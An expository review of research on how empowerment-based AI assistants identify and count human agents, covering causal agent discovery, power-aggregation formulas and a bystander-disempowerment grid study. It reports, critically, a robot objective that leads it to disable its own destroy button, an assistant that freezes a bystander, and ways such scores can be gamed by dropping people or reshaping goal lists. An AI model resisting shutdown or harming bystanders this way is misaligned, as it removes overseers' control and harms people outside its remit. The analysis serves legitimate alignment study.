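Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser description of the same system, with only the action, the state and the reward. This description leaves out the critic, so a change in the world seems to change the action directly, and the system is one agent that pursues reward. They call both descriptions accurate, but the coarser one is more useful for some purposes. A researcher who drew a detailed diagram but treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world.

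The method wrongly merges the human and the robot into one agent in the *assistance game*, a standard model of a helpful AI. In this game, a human knows what she wants, and a robot has to infer it from her behaviour. Each makes two decisions, and both receive the same utility. All four decisions respond to that utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns them to a single agent.

This case breaks the paper's first assumption, that every connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, because here one group belongs to two. The algorithm can't distinguish two decisions by one person from one decision each by two people with the same aim. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this and suggest looking for loops, where the robot's best policy depends on the human's and vice versa. If there is a loop, the decisions may belong to different agents.

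The assistance game closely resembles the situation of an AI meant to empower its user. The better its designers succeed in giving it the user's goals, the more reason this method gives it to treat itself and the user as one agent. Any control the AI gained for itself could then count as the user's.

The algorithm can also miss an agent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent's choice has no effect on its own utility, and the agent can gain only if a second agent adjusts its policy to the first agent's policy. The algorithm labels the first agent's choice as chance. Similarly, it would not count Ana as an agent if all she ever got from her work was a manager's general goodwill.

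### The same firm with and without its payroll

Kenton and colleagues mention the price-setting firm only briefly, but the two algorithms are easy to apply to it. Suppose the firm has no costs and can charge €10 or €15. It sells 100 units a day at €10 or 60 at €15, earning €1,000 or €900, so it charges €10. If customers become less sensitive to price and buy 80 units at €15, the firm can earn €1,200, so it raises its price. This gives an arrow from the customers' behaviour to the pricing policy. The arrow is not terminal, because the firm would stop caring about sales if a contract fixed its profit regardless of them. The arrow from profit is terminal, so the firm has one decision and one utility, and counts as one agent.

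Suppose six people run this firm, and each makes a decision that affects profit. The paper does not discuss staff, so this example is an inference from its algorithms. If the model contains the six decisions and profit, and everyone adjusts to changes in what makes a profit, then terminal arrows run from profit to all six decisions, and the algorithm counts one agent. If the model also contains six wages, and each person adjusts only for their own wage, then the terminal arrows form six separate wage-decision pairs, and the algorithm counts six agents.

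Both models can describe the same firm. Suppose each of the six people receives a tenth of the profit and works only for that money. If the AI includes the payroll in its model, profit is a means to each person's wage, and there are six agents. If it leaves out the payroll, profit has no further effects in the model, but all six decisions still respond to it. Profit then counts as a shared utility and the six people count as one agent, though nobody's contract or behaviour has changed.

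This follows because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, whether a variable is a decision, a utility or chance depends on which other variables are in the model. If a modeller leaves out a utility, its direct causes become utilities instead. If a modeller leaves out a decision, its direct effects can appear as decisions. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision, correct readings are the utility and the thermometer is chance. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the utility if it omits the readings.

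MacDermott and colleagues describe a case where a person stops being an agent. Their model of Mr Jones contains only his sprinkler and the greenness of his grass. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in that model, even though he can still walk around his garden.

Adding more variables does not always bring the count closer to the number of people. Suppose the model of the firm includes the payroll, and the six also share an office where each of them can adjust the heating. Three want it warm and three want it cool. Heating has no effect on wages, and work has no effect on the temperature. The six decisions about work still form six agents. But the six decisions about heating all respond to the temperature, so they form a seventh agent, even though the people in it want opposite things. Ana is now part of two agents, one that earns her wage and one that includes the people who disagree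 with her about the heating. The algorithm groups decisions by what they aim at, so its count matches the number of people only when each person's aims are connected to one another and to nobody else's.

The modeller can't separate the opponents by giving each side its own utility variable, such as "warmth" and "coolness", because a causal model requires variables that an experimenter can change separately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one that wants as few as possible. Their utilities would depend on each other by logic, not by cause and effect. The paper instead defines a utility as a function that an agent applies to the variables, so both agents can care about the same variable.

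In the original method, a modeller could get the right count by adding a variable for each person's overall well-being, which both wages and temperature affect. All of Ana's decisions would then serve Ana's well-being and nobody else's. But an AI that already knows which variable is Ana's well-being has largely identified Ana. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables they know how to measure and change, and warn that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds agents at all. Their algorithms start only after somebody has chosen the variables and the level of detail.

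### When a group behaves as one agent

If an AI can describe the same people as six agents or as one, it would help to know whether the shorter description gets anything wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for this. Take a detailed model with several agents, a simple model that treats them as one, and a rule for translating between the two. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and translates afterwards or the other way round:

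translated result of an intervention in the detailed model = result of the translated intervention in the simple model

They prove that the actor-critic system passes. A critic that predicts as well as possible outputs the true expected reward of each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest expected reward. Together they act as a single agent pursuing reward would, however the experimenter changes the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues had proposed describing the system as one agent but gave no argument for it.

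The test gives a different result for two agents who merely want the same thing. In an office version of the paper's example, Ana and Ben can each use an old or a new calendar program. Each gets 2 points if they both use the new one, 1 point if they both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the old program, neither gains by switching alone, so two people who each respond to the other's choice can keep using it indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick the new program. Treating Ana and Ben as one agent therefore gives the wrong prediction, so the test counts them as two agents even though they have the same goal.

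If each of them instead assumes that the other will adapt, both pick the new program, and the one-agent model is a valid abstraction. So whether Ana and Ben are one agent depends on how they coordinate as well as on what they want. This improves on grouping decisions by shared utilities, which would treat them as one agent in both cases. Six employees who all work for profit but are stuck with incompatible software would count as six agents, though they might count as one if they met and agreed on compatible software.

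The test for being one agent is less reassuring about AI assistants. An assistant that shares its user's goals and anticipates everything she does would pass as one agent with her, while a clumsy one might fail. But passing shows only that describing them as one agent predicts correctly. Describing them as two agents is just as accurate, so an AI that has to count people can keep using that description.

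Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if none of a group's parts ever changes its policy in response to anything, the group is not an agent either, except in the trivial sense in which anything can count as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. This rules out groups of solar panels or locked timers, however large.

For groups of people they ran a simulation with 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

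aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers changed how much the citizens liked pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tested whether a model with five agents, one for each country, could predict the new pollution levels. As a baseline they always predicted the levels from before the change.

Under the first voting rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. With this rule, the five-agent model cut the baseline's error by 95.0%. When each country chose the median of its citizens' preferred levels, the model cut the error by 88.6%. When each country let a randomly drawn citizen decide, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline.

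These percentages don't measure how much of an agent each country is. Under the first rule, each country is exactly an agent, because adding up its citizens' utilities gives another formula of the same form, with larger a, b and d. The missing 5% comes from the neural network, which had to learn the translation from examples. The result for the random draw is also less clear than it looks, because one citizen's goals fully explain what the country does on each occasion, even though no goal lasts from one draw to the next.

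The largest of these countries had 412 citizens. Treating it as one agent is a good way to forecast pollution, but a citizen who loses every vote does not control the outcome. An AI that used the same model to count who has control would have no entry for that citizen.

Neither method can start from the office AI's year of records. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data and leave the question of when observation alone would be enough to future work. Jørgensen and colleagues trained their neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions. The office AI could run its experiments inside its own world model, changing Ana's salary there a thousand times without affecting her. But it would then discover only the responses already built into the model.

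### Four choices behind every count

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends Kenton and colleagues' point about variables to everything else that makes something an agent. The observer chooses a boundary and standards for causation, goals and adaptation, and these four choices make up a *reference frame*.

The paper illustrates the agent boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity.

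The observer must also choose the causal variables, which determine where an action seems to start. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the cause lies in the ball and its operator, though one could also describe falling as the wall's action. The paper relies on Kenton and colleagues for this step. The firm with and without its payroll is an example of this choice.

The observer then needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. One can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or that a broken thermostat's goal is 20 degrees because it always sets the room to that temperature. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally.

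The observer decides which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A program that follows a fixed table of situations and responses adapts if responding differently to different situations is enough, but not if the table itself has to change.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, and argue that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively.

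Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this relativity because it would make agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than be an objective feature of a system. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done before, and only these can be agents, though not all of them are.

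The objection overstates what follows from frame-dependence. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves slowly relative to the train and fast relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Likewise, once the AI has put the payroll in its model, anybody who runs the experiments will find six agents. But physicists have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has supplied anything similar for agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves a precise definition of a frame and a proof of its main claim to later work.

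The alternative from Kagan and colleagues also requires choices. They list the classic on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches between fully on and fully off, in Class II, so a device's class seems to depend on how it is described. They also classify a whole system by the most advanced processing it contains, which is a bigger problem for counting people. Ana is in Class III, and so are Ana with her phone, her team, the firm, and the office building while she is in it. An AI could use the test to avoid counting thermostats as people, but not to decide whether the firm is six units or one. Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another, as in all living things.

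*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives no rule for choosing a frame. It mentions one candidate, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. That could mean choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. For an AI that counts control, this has the same drawback as choosing boundaries by simplicity, because the best model for forecasting the firm's prices may well leave out the payroll and contain a single agent. Designers who want six people to count need a reason unrelated to forecasting, such as that each person's life can go well or badly.

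## Naming the agents by hand

Designers can skip the search for agents by telling the AI who the people are. For example, they might list Ana, Ben and their four colleagues in the office, along with what each can do and might want, and the AI starts from that list.

In most proposals for an AI that empowers people, the designer specifies who those people are. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggested that a robot should protect the empowerment of its human partner. This would replace the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. They argued that robots don't understand the word "harm", and even lawyers disagree about what it covers, but a robot can calculate empowerment from a model of how actions affect later perceptions. The designer no longer has to define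 "harm" but does have to pick out the human whose actions and perceptions the calculation uses. Most of the later assistants that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues survey also serve one human whom the designer has picked out, and only a few involve several.

Listing agents by hand has advantages over finding them automatically. Six cashiers who follow the same script appear on a list as six people, though a search for Markov blankets would merge them. There are still six whether or not the model includes the payroll. The list can also include a completely paralysed woman, who would fail a test that identifies agents by whether they adapt. And anyone the designer forgot can discover the omission by reading the list, which would be hard if an algorithm had drawn the boundaries from several thousand columns of numbers.

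After naming "Ana" as an agent, the designer still has to set her boundary by specifying which actions count as hers. For example, the designer has to decide whether to include the signal from her phone to the boiler.

### Power as a number of attainable goals

The most developed objective built on such a list is in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their robot's world model contains a set of humans, H. For each human h, the model includes the actions open to h, a set of goals h might have, and a prediction of how h would behave when pursuing each goal. A goal is a condition of the world, such as "the lamp is on". The robot never tries to work out which goal h really has.

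The robot first estimates how capable each person is of attaining each goal. This capability, C(h, g), is the probability that person h would reach goal g if they were trying to, discounted for each step of delay. Because it depends on what everyone else does in the meantime, the robot assumes that the others pursue goals of their own and averages over all the goals they might have.

It then combines the capabilities into h's individual power:

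I(h) = log2 [ sum over g of C(h, g)^ζ ]

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If Ana can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log2 k bits, the same as the empowerment of someone with k reliable outcomes. Uncertain goals count for less. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two goals, she has four goals with a capability of 1/2 each. With ζ = 2, the squared capabilities add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits, whereas a choice between two certain goals gives 1 bit. Individual power is therefore roughly the number of goals a person could attain, measured in bits and adjusted for reliability.

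A measure based on goals avoids the problem of the seven toggles, in which a human had 9 bits of empowerment even though every goal was blocked. A toggle that serves no listed goal adds nothing to individual power.

The measure also allows for human error. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops adding options when the extra choice no longer makes up for the extra mistakes, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. In their simplest model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a higher β means that the person chooses more accurately. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. The robot also asks for confirmation once before it acts if a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

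Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In one example, the robot can disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot could never help the human again. Whether people can still destroy the robot therefore depends on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness.

### Combining the people on the list

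To get a single score for everyone in H, the robot uses this aggregation rule:

P = −log2 [ sum over h in H of 2^(−ξ I(h)) ]

Each person adds a term to the sum, and the term shrinks as the person's power grows. The parameter ξ, which is greater than 0, sets how fast it shrinks. Suppose ξ = 1, Ana has 1 bit of power and Ben has 3. Ana's term is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/8, so P = −log2 0.625, or about 0.68. Raising Ben's power without limit would remove only his 1/8 and bring P to 1. One more bit for Ana would bring P to about 1.42, so the robot has much more reason to help her.

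Heitzig and Potham derive this rule from axioms, conditions that they think any reasonable score should meet. Four of them matter most for the choice of units:

- *Individualism*: the score depends only on how much individual power each person has. What people could do together does not enter separately.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who has which amount. If Ana and Ben swapped their power, the score would stay the same.
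- *Disempowerment Focus*: adding a person with unlimited power to the list leaves the score unchanged, so nobody's great power can make up for someone else's lack of it.
- *Inequality Aversion*: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, provided that the giver does not end up with less than the receiver. If Ben gave Ana one of his bits, they would have 2 bits each and P would rise from 0.68 to 1.

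A further axiom says that if everyone's goals take longer to reach, so that all capabilities shrink by the same factor, the robot should still rank situations in the same order. Such a delay takes the same number of bits from each person. Together with some standard conditions, the axiom leaves three ways to score each person before adding up the scores: a function that grows exponentially with the person's bits, the bits themselves, or a negative term that shrinks towards zero. The exponential function would reward taking power from the weak, and a plain sum of bits would not depend on who has them. Inequality Aversion rules out both, which leaves the negative term used in the formula.

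The rule is meant to protect a person's last remaining choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if Ana and k other people have 1 bit each, and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain for the others can make up for reducing Ana to 0 bits. They acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by arguing that everyone has certain minimal rights.

In larger groups, however, the protection is weak unless ξ is large. With ξ = 1, it guards against the gains of only one other person. Suppose all six people in the office have two options each, so the six terms of 1/2 add up to 3. If Ana loses her choice while each of her colleagues gets a third option, the sum falls to 1 + 5/3, or about 2.67, and the score goes up. Protecting Ana from this trade requires a ξ of about 1.9, and protecting her however much her five colleagues gain requires about 2.6. In a city of a million people,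 protecting her however much the others gain would require a ξ of about 20, and the robot's score would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

P describes a single moment, so to choose actions the robot combines P over all future times, with an aversion to periods of low power and to uncertainty. It favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important about power.

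### What the list leaves open

The axioms govern how to combine the power of the people in H, but not who belongs in H. This matters because each person with limited power adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the score. If everyone has the same power, each doubling of the number of people lowers P by one bit. Dropping Ana from the list of two would raise P from 0.68 to 3. In the paper H is fixed, so the robot can't improve its score by removing anyone. But if a designer took H from the firm's current payroll, dismissing Ana would raise the score.

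At the end of their paper, Heitzig and Potham mention the question of who counts as human. They expect it to arise in very large settings, along with problems of population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they add that any other approach to aligning AI would face the same issue. That is fair, but the list can also be wrong in small settings. A designer who copied the names from the office's seating plan would leave out the cleaner, even though nobody doubts that the cleaner is human.

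Some things are possible only if people act together, such as opening a safe that needs two keys. When the robot calculates Ana's power to open it, it assumes that Ben is busy with whatever goal he has, so it may find that neither of them has much control over the safe. A footnote in the 2026 paper suggests instead defining a collective power for every group of people, based on goals the group might have and its ability to attain them together, and then computing P from the power of all these groups. This would mean giving up the axiom of Individualism, but the designer would no longer have to choose between persons, teams and the firm, because all of them would be included. However, the number of groups grows quickly. Six people form 63 groups, counting each person as a group of one, and thirty people form more than a billion. The footnote also doesn't explain where a group's goals come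 from, or whether a person who belongs to many groups should count many times.

The 2025 paper brings in groups for a different reason, which is to make its method work at a larger scale than in its experiment. The experiment used a small grid world with one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door, and listed every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. For larger settings, the paper suggests planning with coarser states and actions and with "groups of humans". This could save a great deal of computation, but if the robot treated each department as one unit, its aversion to inequality would apply between departments and no longer between the people inside them.

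The designer's choice of goals can distort the score even when the list of people is right. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical dimmable lamps. The designer lists two goals for Ben, "on" and "off", but eight for Ana, "off" and seven brightness levels. The robot will credit Ben with 1 bit and Ana with 3, and will direct its help to Ben. Heitzig and Potham recognise that people describe some goals in many more variations than others, and that this can lead to mistakes and manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals.

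The appendix to the 2026 paper proposes making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list of goals. The score then depends on how finely the world model divides things into states. Heitzig and Potham had themselves objected in 2025 that goals consisting of single states cause problems when someone refines the model. The proposal also counts things that happen anyway toward a person's power. In a model with one state for each day of the week, a woman locked in a room all week reaches all seven states whatever she does, so all seven count as attainable goals. If the discount for delay is slight, the formula gives her about 2.8 bits of power, even though her empowerment is 0 bits because nothing she does affects which state comes next.

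Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of risk, writing that the world model's training, its level of detail and the choice of goals could each produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and hence "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. They also leave people's power over one another for later work. This is a large omission for an office, because Ana and her manager could have the same number of bits even if the manager can take most of Ana's away.

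### What happens to someone who is not on the list

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that serves one person in a space shared with others. In one example, an AI that runs a manager's calendar keeps booking the few meeting rooms and the best times, so the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange its own work. This can happen without the assistant intending it or even having any information about what the others want.

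To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds with three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and when either reaches theirs, a new one appears elsewhere. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

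The researchers estimated an agent's empowerment by having it try each possible first move while the other agents moved at random, then having all the agents move at random. The estimate is the amount of information that the first move carries about the agent's position three steps after the start. It uses each first move equally often instead of searching for the mix that maximizes this information, so it can be lower than empowerment in the strict sense. They said that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over an episode than it would have with an assistant that acts at random.

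They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
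| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The overall range is therefore 27 to 96%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite 27 to 56%, which comes from the empowerment column alone.

These rates measure how often bystanders lost empowerment but not how much, since the definition counts any loss, however small. If the researchers applied it literally, an assistant that helped and hindered bystanders at random would score about 50%. In that case, the 96% is strong evidence of a systematic effect, while 43% or 56% could largely reflect assistants that had no consistent effect on bystanders.

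Individual layouts give the clearest evidence for particular kinds of harm. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. An assistant able to move any box left that box in place because the user's goal never appeared in the corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It is less clearly a harm, since the assistant only failed to help someone who was already stuck.

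The two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. A bystander who wanders into the user's path makes it less certain that the user will reach the goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated these movements as noise, and that freezing the bystander was an effective way to remove it. Its objective did not penalize freezing. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so it had already accounted for the bystander's movements and had less to gain by stopping them.

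The authors offer this explanation as a hypothesis. One could test it by giving the empowerment-maximising assistant a more realistic model of the bystander and checking whether the assistant froze the bystander more often. If the explanation is correct, the bystander was relatively safe because of an assumption about background behaviour the researchers made for the sake of the calculation. A designer who improved that assumption might remove the protection without noticing.

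More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Among those that maximised the user's empowerment, the disempowerment rate for bystanders fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had a body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues think such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. They also prove a general condition for disempowerment, though it is little more than adding up gains and losses. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant often chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander, and the total losses exceed whatever the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour.

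The obvious remedy is to add the bystander to the list. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before its goal would count. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals significantly more often, but the user reached its own significantly less often.

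The user's loss is not necessarily a fault, because some of what the user had before came at the bystander's expense. But it gives anyone who sells a personal assistant a reason to keep the list of agents short. The equal weights are also open to question, because in a plain sum of empowerment a bit counts the same whether it goes to the person with the most control or the least. Heitzig and Potham designed their rule to avoid this, while Yang and colleagues say that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. They add that the joint objective may be hard to use with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions are open to each of them. A calendar assistant may know this about the manager's own team, but probably not about a visitor who needs a meeting room for an hour.

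## Computing control for persons, teams and a firm

Suppose a firm has four employees and the designer has listed all of them correctly. Ana and Ben form one team, and Chloe and Dev form the other. The AI can still add up the control of four persons, two teams or one firm. It must choose one of three plans for settling some open matters:

- Plan A gives each person a yes-or-no matter of their own, such as whether to work from home on Fridays.
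- Plan B gives each team one matter with 8 outcomes, such as which of eight software packages to use. Each member picks a number from 0 to 7, and the sum mod 8, meaning the remainder after division by 8, fixes the outcome. If Ana picks 5 and Ben picks 6, the sum is 11 and their team gets package 3.
- Plan C gives the whole firm one matter with 128 outcomes, such as which of 128 offices to rent. All four pick a number from 0 to 127, and the sum mod 128 fixes the outcome.

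No real firm would choose an office like this, but the rule lets us calculate exactly in an extreme case, where the effect of one person's choice depends entirely on what the others choose.

### Three plans and three ways of counting

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a form of mutual information that makes the calculation easy:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

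H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the unit's action A. A unit has a lot of control if the state could turn out in many ways and the unit's action accounts for the difference. S consists of the outcomes of all the matters in a plan. For the background behaviour, we assume everyone outside the unit picks each option with equal probability, independently of everyone else.

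Under Plan A, if Ana says yes half the time, the uncertainty about the four answers is 4 bits. Learning her choice settles her answer and leaves 3 bits for the other three, so she has 4 − 3 = 1 bit of control. The four persons have 4 bits in total. Each team settles two matters and has 2 bits, so the teams also have 4 bits in total, as does the firm.

Under Plan B, Ben is equally likely to pick any number from 0 to 7. Whatever Ana picks, each of the eight outcomes follows from exactly one of Ben's numbers, so all eight remain equally likely. Learning Ana's choice therefore leaves the uncertainty about their team's package at 3 bits. She has 0 bits of control, and so does everyone else.

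To measure a team, the AI has to treat two people's choices as one action. *Empowerment*, the 2013 introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, says this is always possible because one variable can represent several actuators. Ana's and Ben's numbers become a single action with 64 possible values, eight for each outcome. Together they can get any of the eight packages, so they have log2 8 = 3 bits. The two teams total 6 bits. The firm controls both matters, which have 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of outcomes, so it also has 6 bits.

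Under Plan C, neither a single person nor a team has any control. Ana and Ben can fix the sum of their two numbers, but Chloe's and Dev's numbers then make every office equally likely. Even three of the four have 0 bits if the fourth chooses at random. Only the whole firm has control, with log2 128 = 7 bits.

| Unit | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Teams | 4 | 6 | 0 |
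| Firm | 4 | 6 | 7 |

An AI therefore chooses Plan A if it counts persons, Plan B if it counts teams, and Plan C if it counts the firm. The employees and their options under each plan are the same in every row. Under Plan C, no employee acting alone can influence anything.

### What everyone else does in the meantime

Treating colleagues' choices as uniformly random can be justified by averaging over their possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham do. If Ben would pick a different number for each of his eight possible goals, this averaging makes his number uniformly random.

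The AI could instead assume that everyone outside the unit has already chosen a number and that these numbers are known. If Ben always picks 6, Ana can get any of the eight packages by choosing her own number, so she has 3 bits. Ben also has 3 bits when Ana's number is fixed. By the same reasoning, each person has 7 bits under Plan C. The totals become 4, 12 and 28 bits for persons and 4, 6 and 14 for teams, and stay at 4, 6 and 7 for the firm. Plan C now has the highest total under all three ways of counting.

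The agreement between the three does not support this assumption, because 28 bits of control over one choice of office is impossible. That much control would require about 268 million distinguishable outcomes, and there are only 128. The AI got 28 bits by counting the same 7 bits four times, once for each person.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, set out the limits that apply when two agents, A and B, act on one shared result R:

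A's information ≤ I(A; R | B)

B's information ≤ I(B; R | A)

A's and B's information together ≤ I(A, B; R)

In one of their examples, two agents each send a 0 or a 1, and the result shows only whether the two differ. Each agent can convey up to 1 bit if the other's choice is known, but the two together can't convey more than 1 bit. Plan B works the same way with eight numbers instead of two. Ana and Ben each have a limit of 3 bits, and their combined limit is also 3 bits, so adding their individual limits to get 6 overstates what they can convey together.

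Capdepuy and colleagues also note that two agents who act at the same time can't know each other's actions, except through a shared source of information. The assumption that the others' choices are fixed and known does hold for whoever chooses last. Suppose the four employees pick their numbers under Plan C in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, and each sees the earlier numbers while the later ones are still random. The first three have 0 bits when they choose, and Dev has 7. The total of 28 bits comes from counting 7 for each employee, as if each chose last.

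Under Plan B with the same order, Ben and Dev have 3 bits each. The totals for persons are 4, 6 and 7, the same as for the firm. For these plans, this follows from the chain rule of information theory, which splits what a group's actions reveal into what the first person's action reveals, what the second person's action adds, and so on. Taking turns removes the double counting, but it gives all the control over the office to one person.

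Real colleagues are usually somewhere between random and fixed. Suppose each has a customary number and picks it most of the time, but otherwise picks any of the remaining numbers with equal probability. For a matter with n outcomes that depends on a sum mod n,

one person's control = log2 n − H(sum of the other people's numbers)

If Ben keeps to his habit 90% of the time, the uncertainty about his number is 0.75 bits, and Ana has 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits of control. Under Plan C the other three can all deviate, so their sum is harder to predict. Its uncertainty is about 2.7 bits, which still leaves Ana about 4.3 of the 7 bits. The table gives the totals for four persons.

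| What each colleague does | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps to habit 60% of the time | 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Keeps to habit 70% of the time | 4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Keeps to habit 90% of the time | 4 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| Always picks the same number | 4 | 12 | 28 |

An AI that counts persons changes from Plan A to Plan C somewhere between 60% and 70%. A modest error in its model of office habits could reverse its choice even if the units stay the same. A designer who says that the AI counts persons therefore also needs to specify how it models everyone else's choices. Treating those choices as random and treating them as fixed give different measures of a person's control, which lead to different plans in this example.

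It also matters who knows the others' choices. Suppose Ben always picks 6, and the AI knows this, but Ana believes he picks 5. She then always gets the package after the one she wants. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because each of her numbers reliably leads to a different package. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a measure of how much events reveal about a person's goal. If someone rewires a working interface so that every goal produces the wrong outcome, the measure stays the same, but the chance of attaining any goal drops to zero.

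Counted control can also depend on how much S includes about other people. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, reports an early experiment in which two agents moved around an eight-by-eight grid. Each sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's. The agents had more empowerment the more they sensed of each other, provided that they could collide and so block each other. The calculation did not let them adapt their actions to what they sensed, so the increase probably came from counting their effects on each other, which the poorer sensors did not detect. In the firm, S includes every outcome for every unit, so differences of this kind do not affect the totals.

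### Putting the bits into the aggregation rule

So far the totals have been plain sums. Heitzig and Potham's rule, which gives more weight to people with little power, might be expected to handle the units better. With ξ = 1, it is

P = −log2 [ sum over units of 2^(−bits) ]

In the first set of figures, with random colleagues, each person has 1 bit under Plan A and contributes 1/2. The four terms add up to 2, so P = −1. Under Plans B and C, each person has 0 bits and contributes 1, so the terms add up to 4 and P = −2. For teams, Plan A gives P = 1, because each team has 2 bits and contributes 1/4. Plan B gives P = 2, because two terms of 1/8 add up to 1/4, and Plan C gives P = −1. With only one unit, P is the number of bits.

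| Unit | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Teams | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Firm | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Each way of counting favours the same plan as before. Aversion to inequality makes no difference here, because the units in any one row have equal control under each plan.

The rule also doesn't prevent double counting. If the AI assumes that everyone else's choice is fixed and known, Plans A, B and C score −1, 1 and 5 for persons, so it chooses Plan C. The rule does make a difference when people take turns. The sum for Plan C is then 1 each for Ana, Ben and Chloe, plus 1/128 for Dev, which gives a score of about −1.59. Plan B scores about −1.17 and Plan A still scores −1. P therefore favours Plan A, because Plan C leaves three people with no control, whereas a plain sum of the same bits would favour Plan C.

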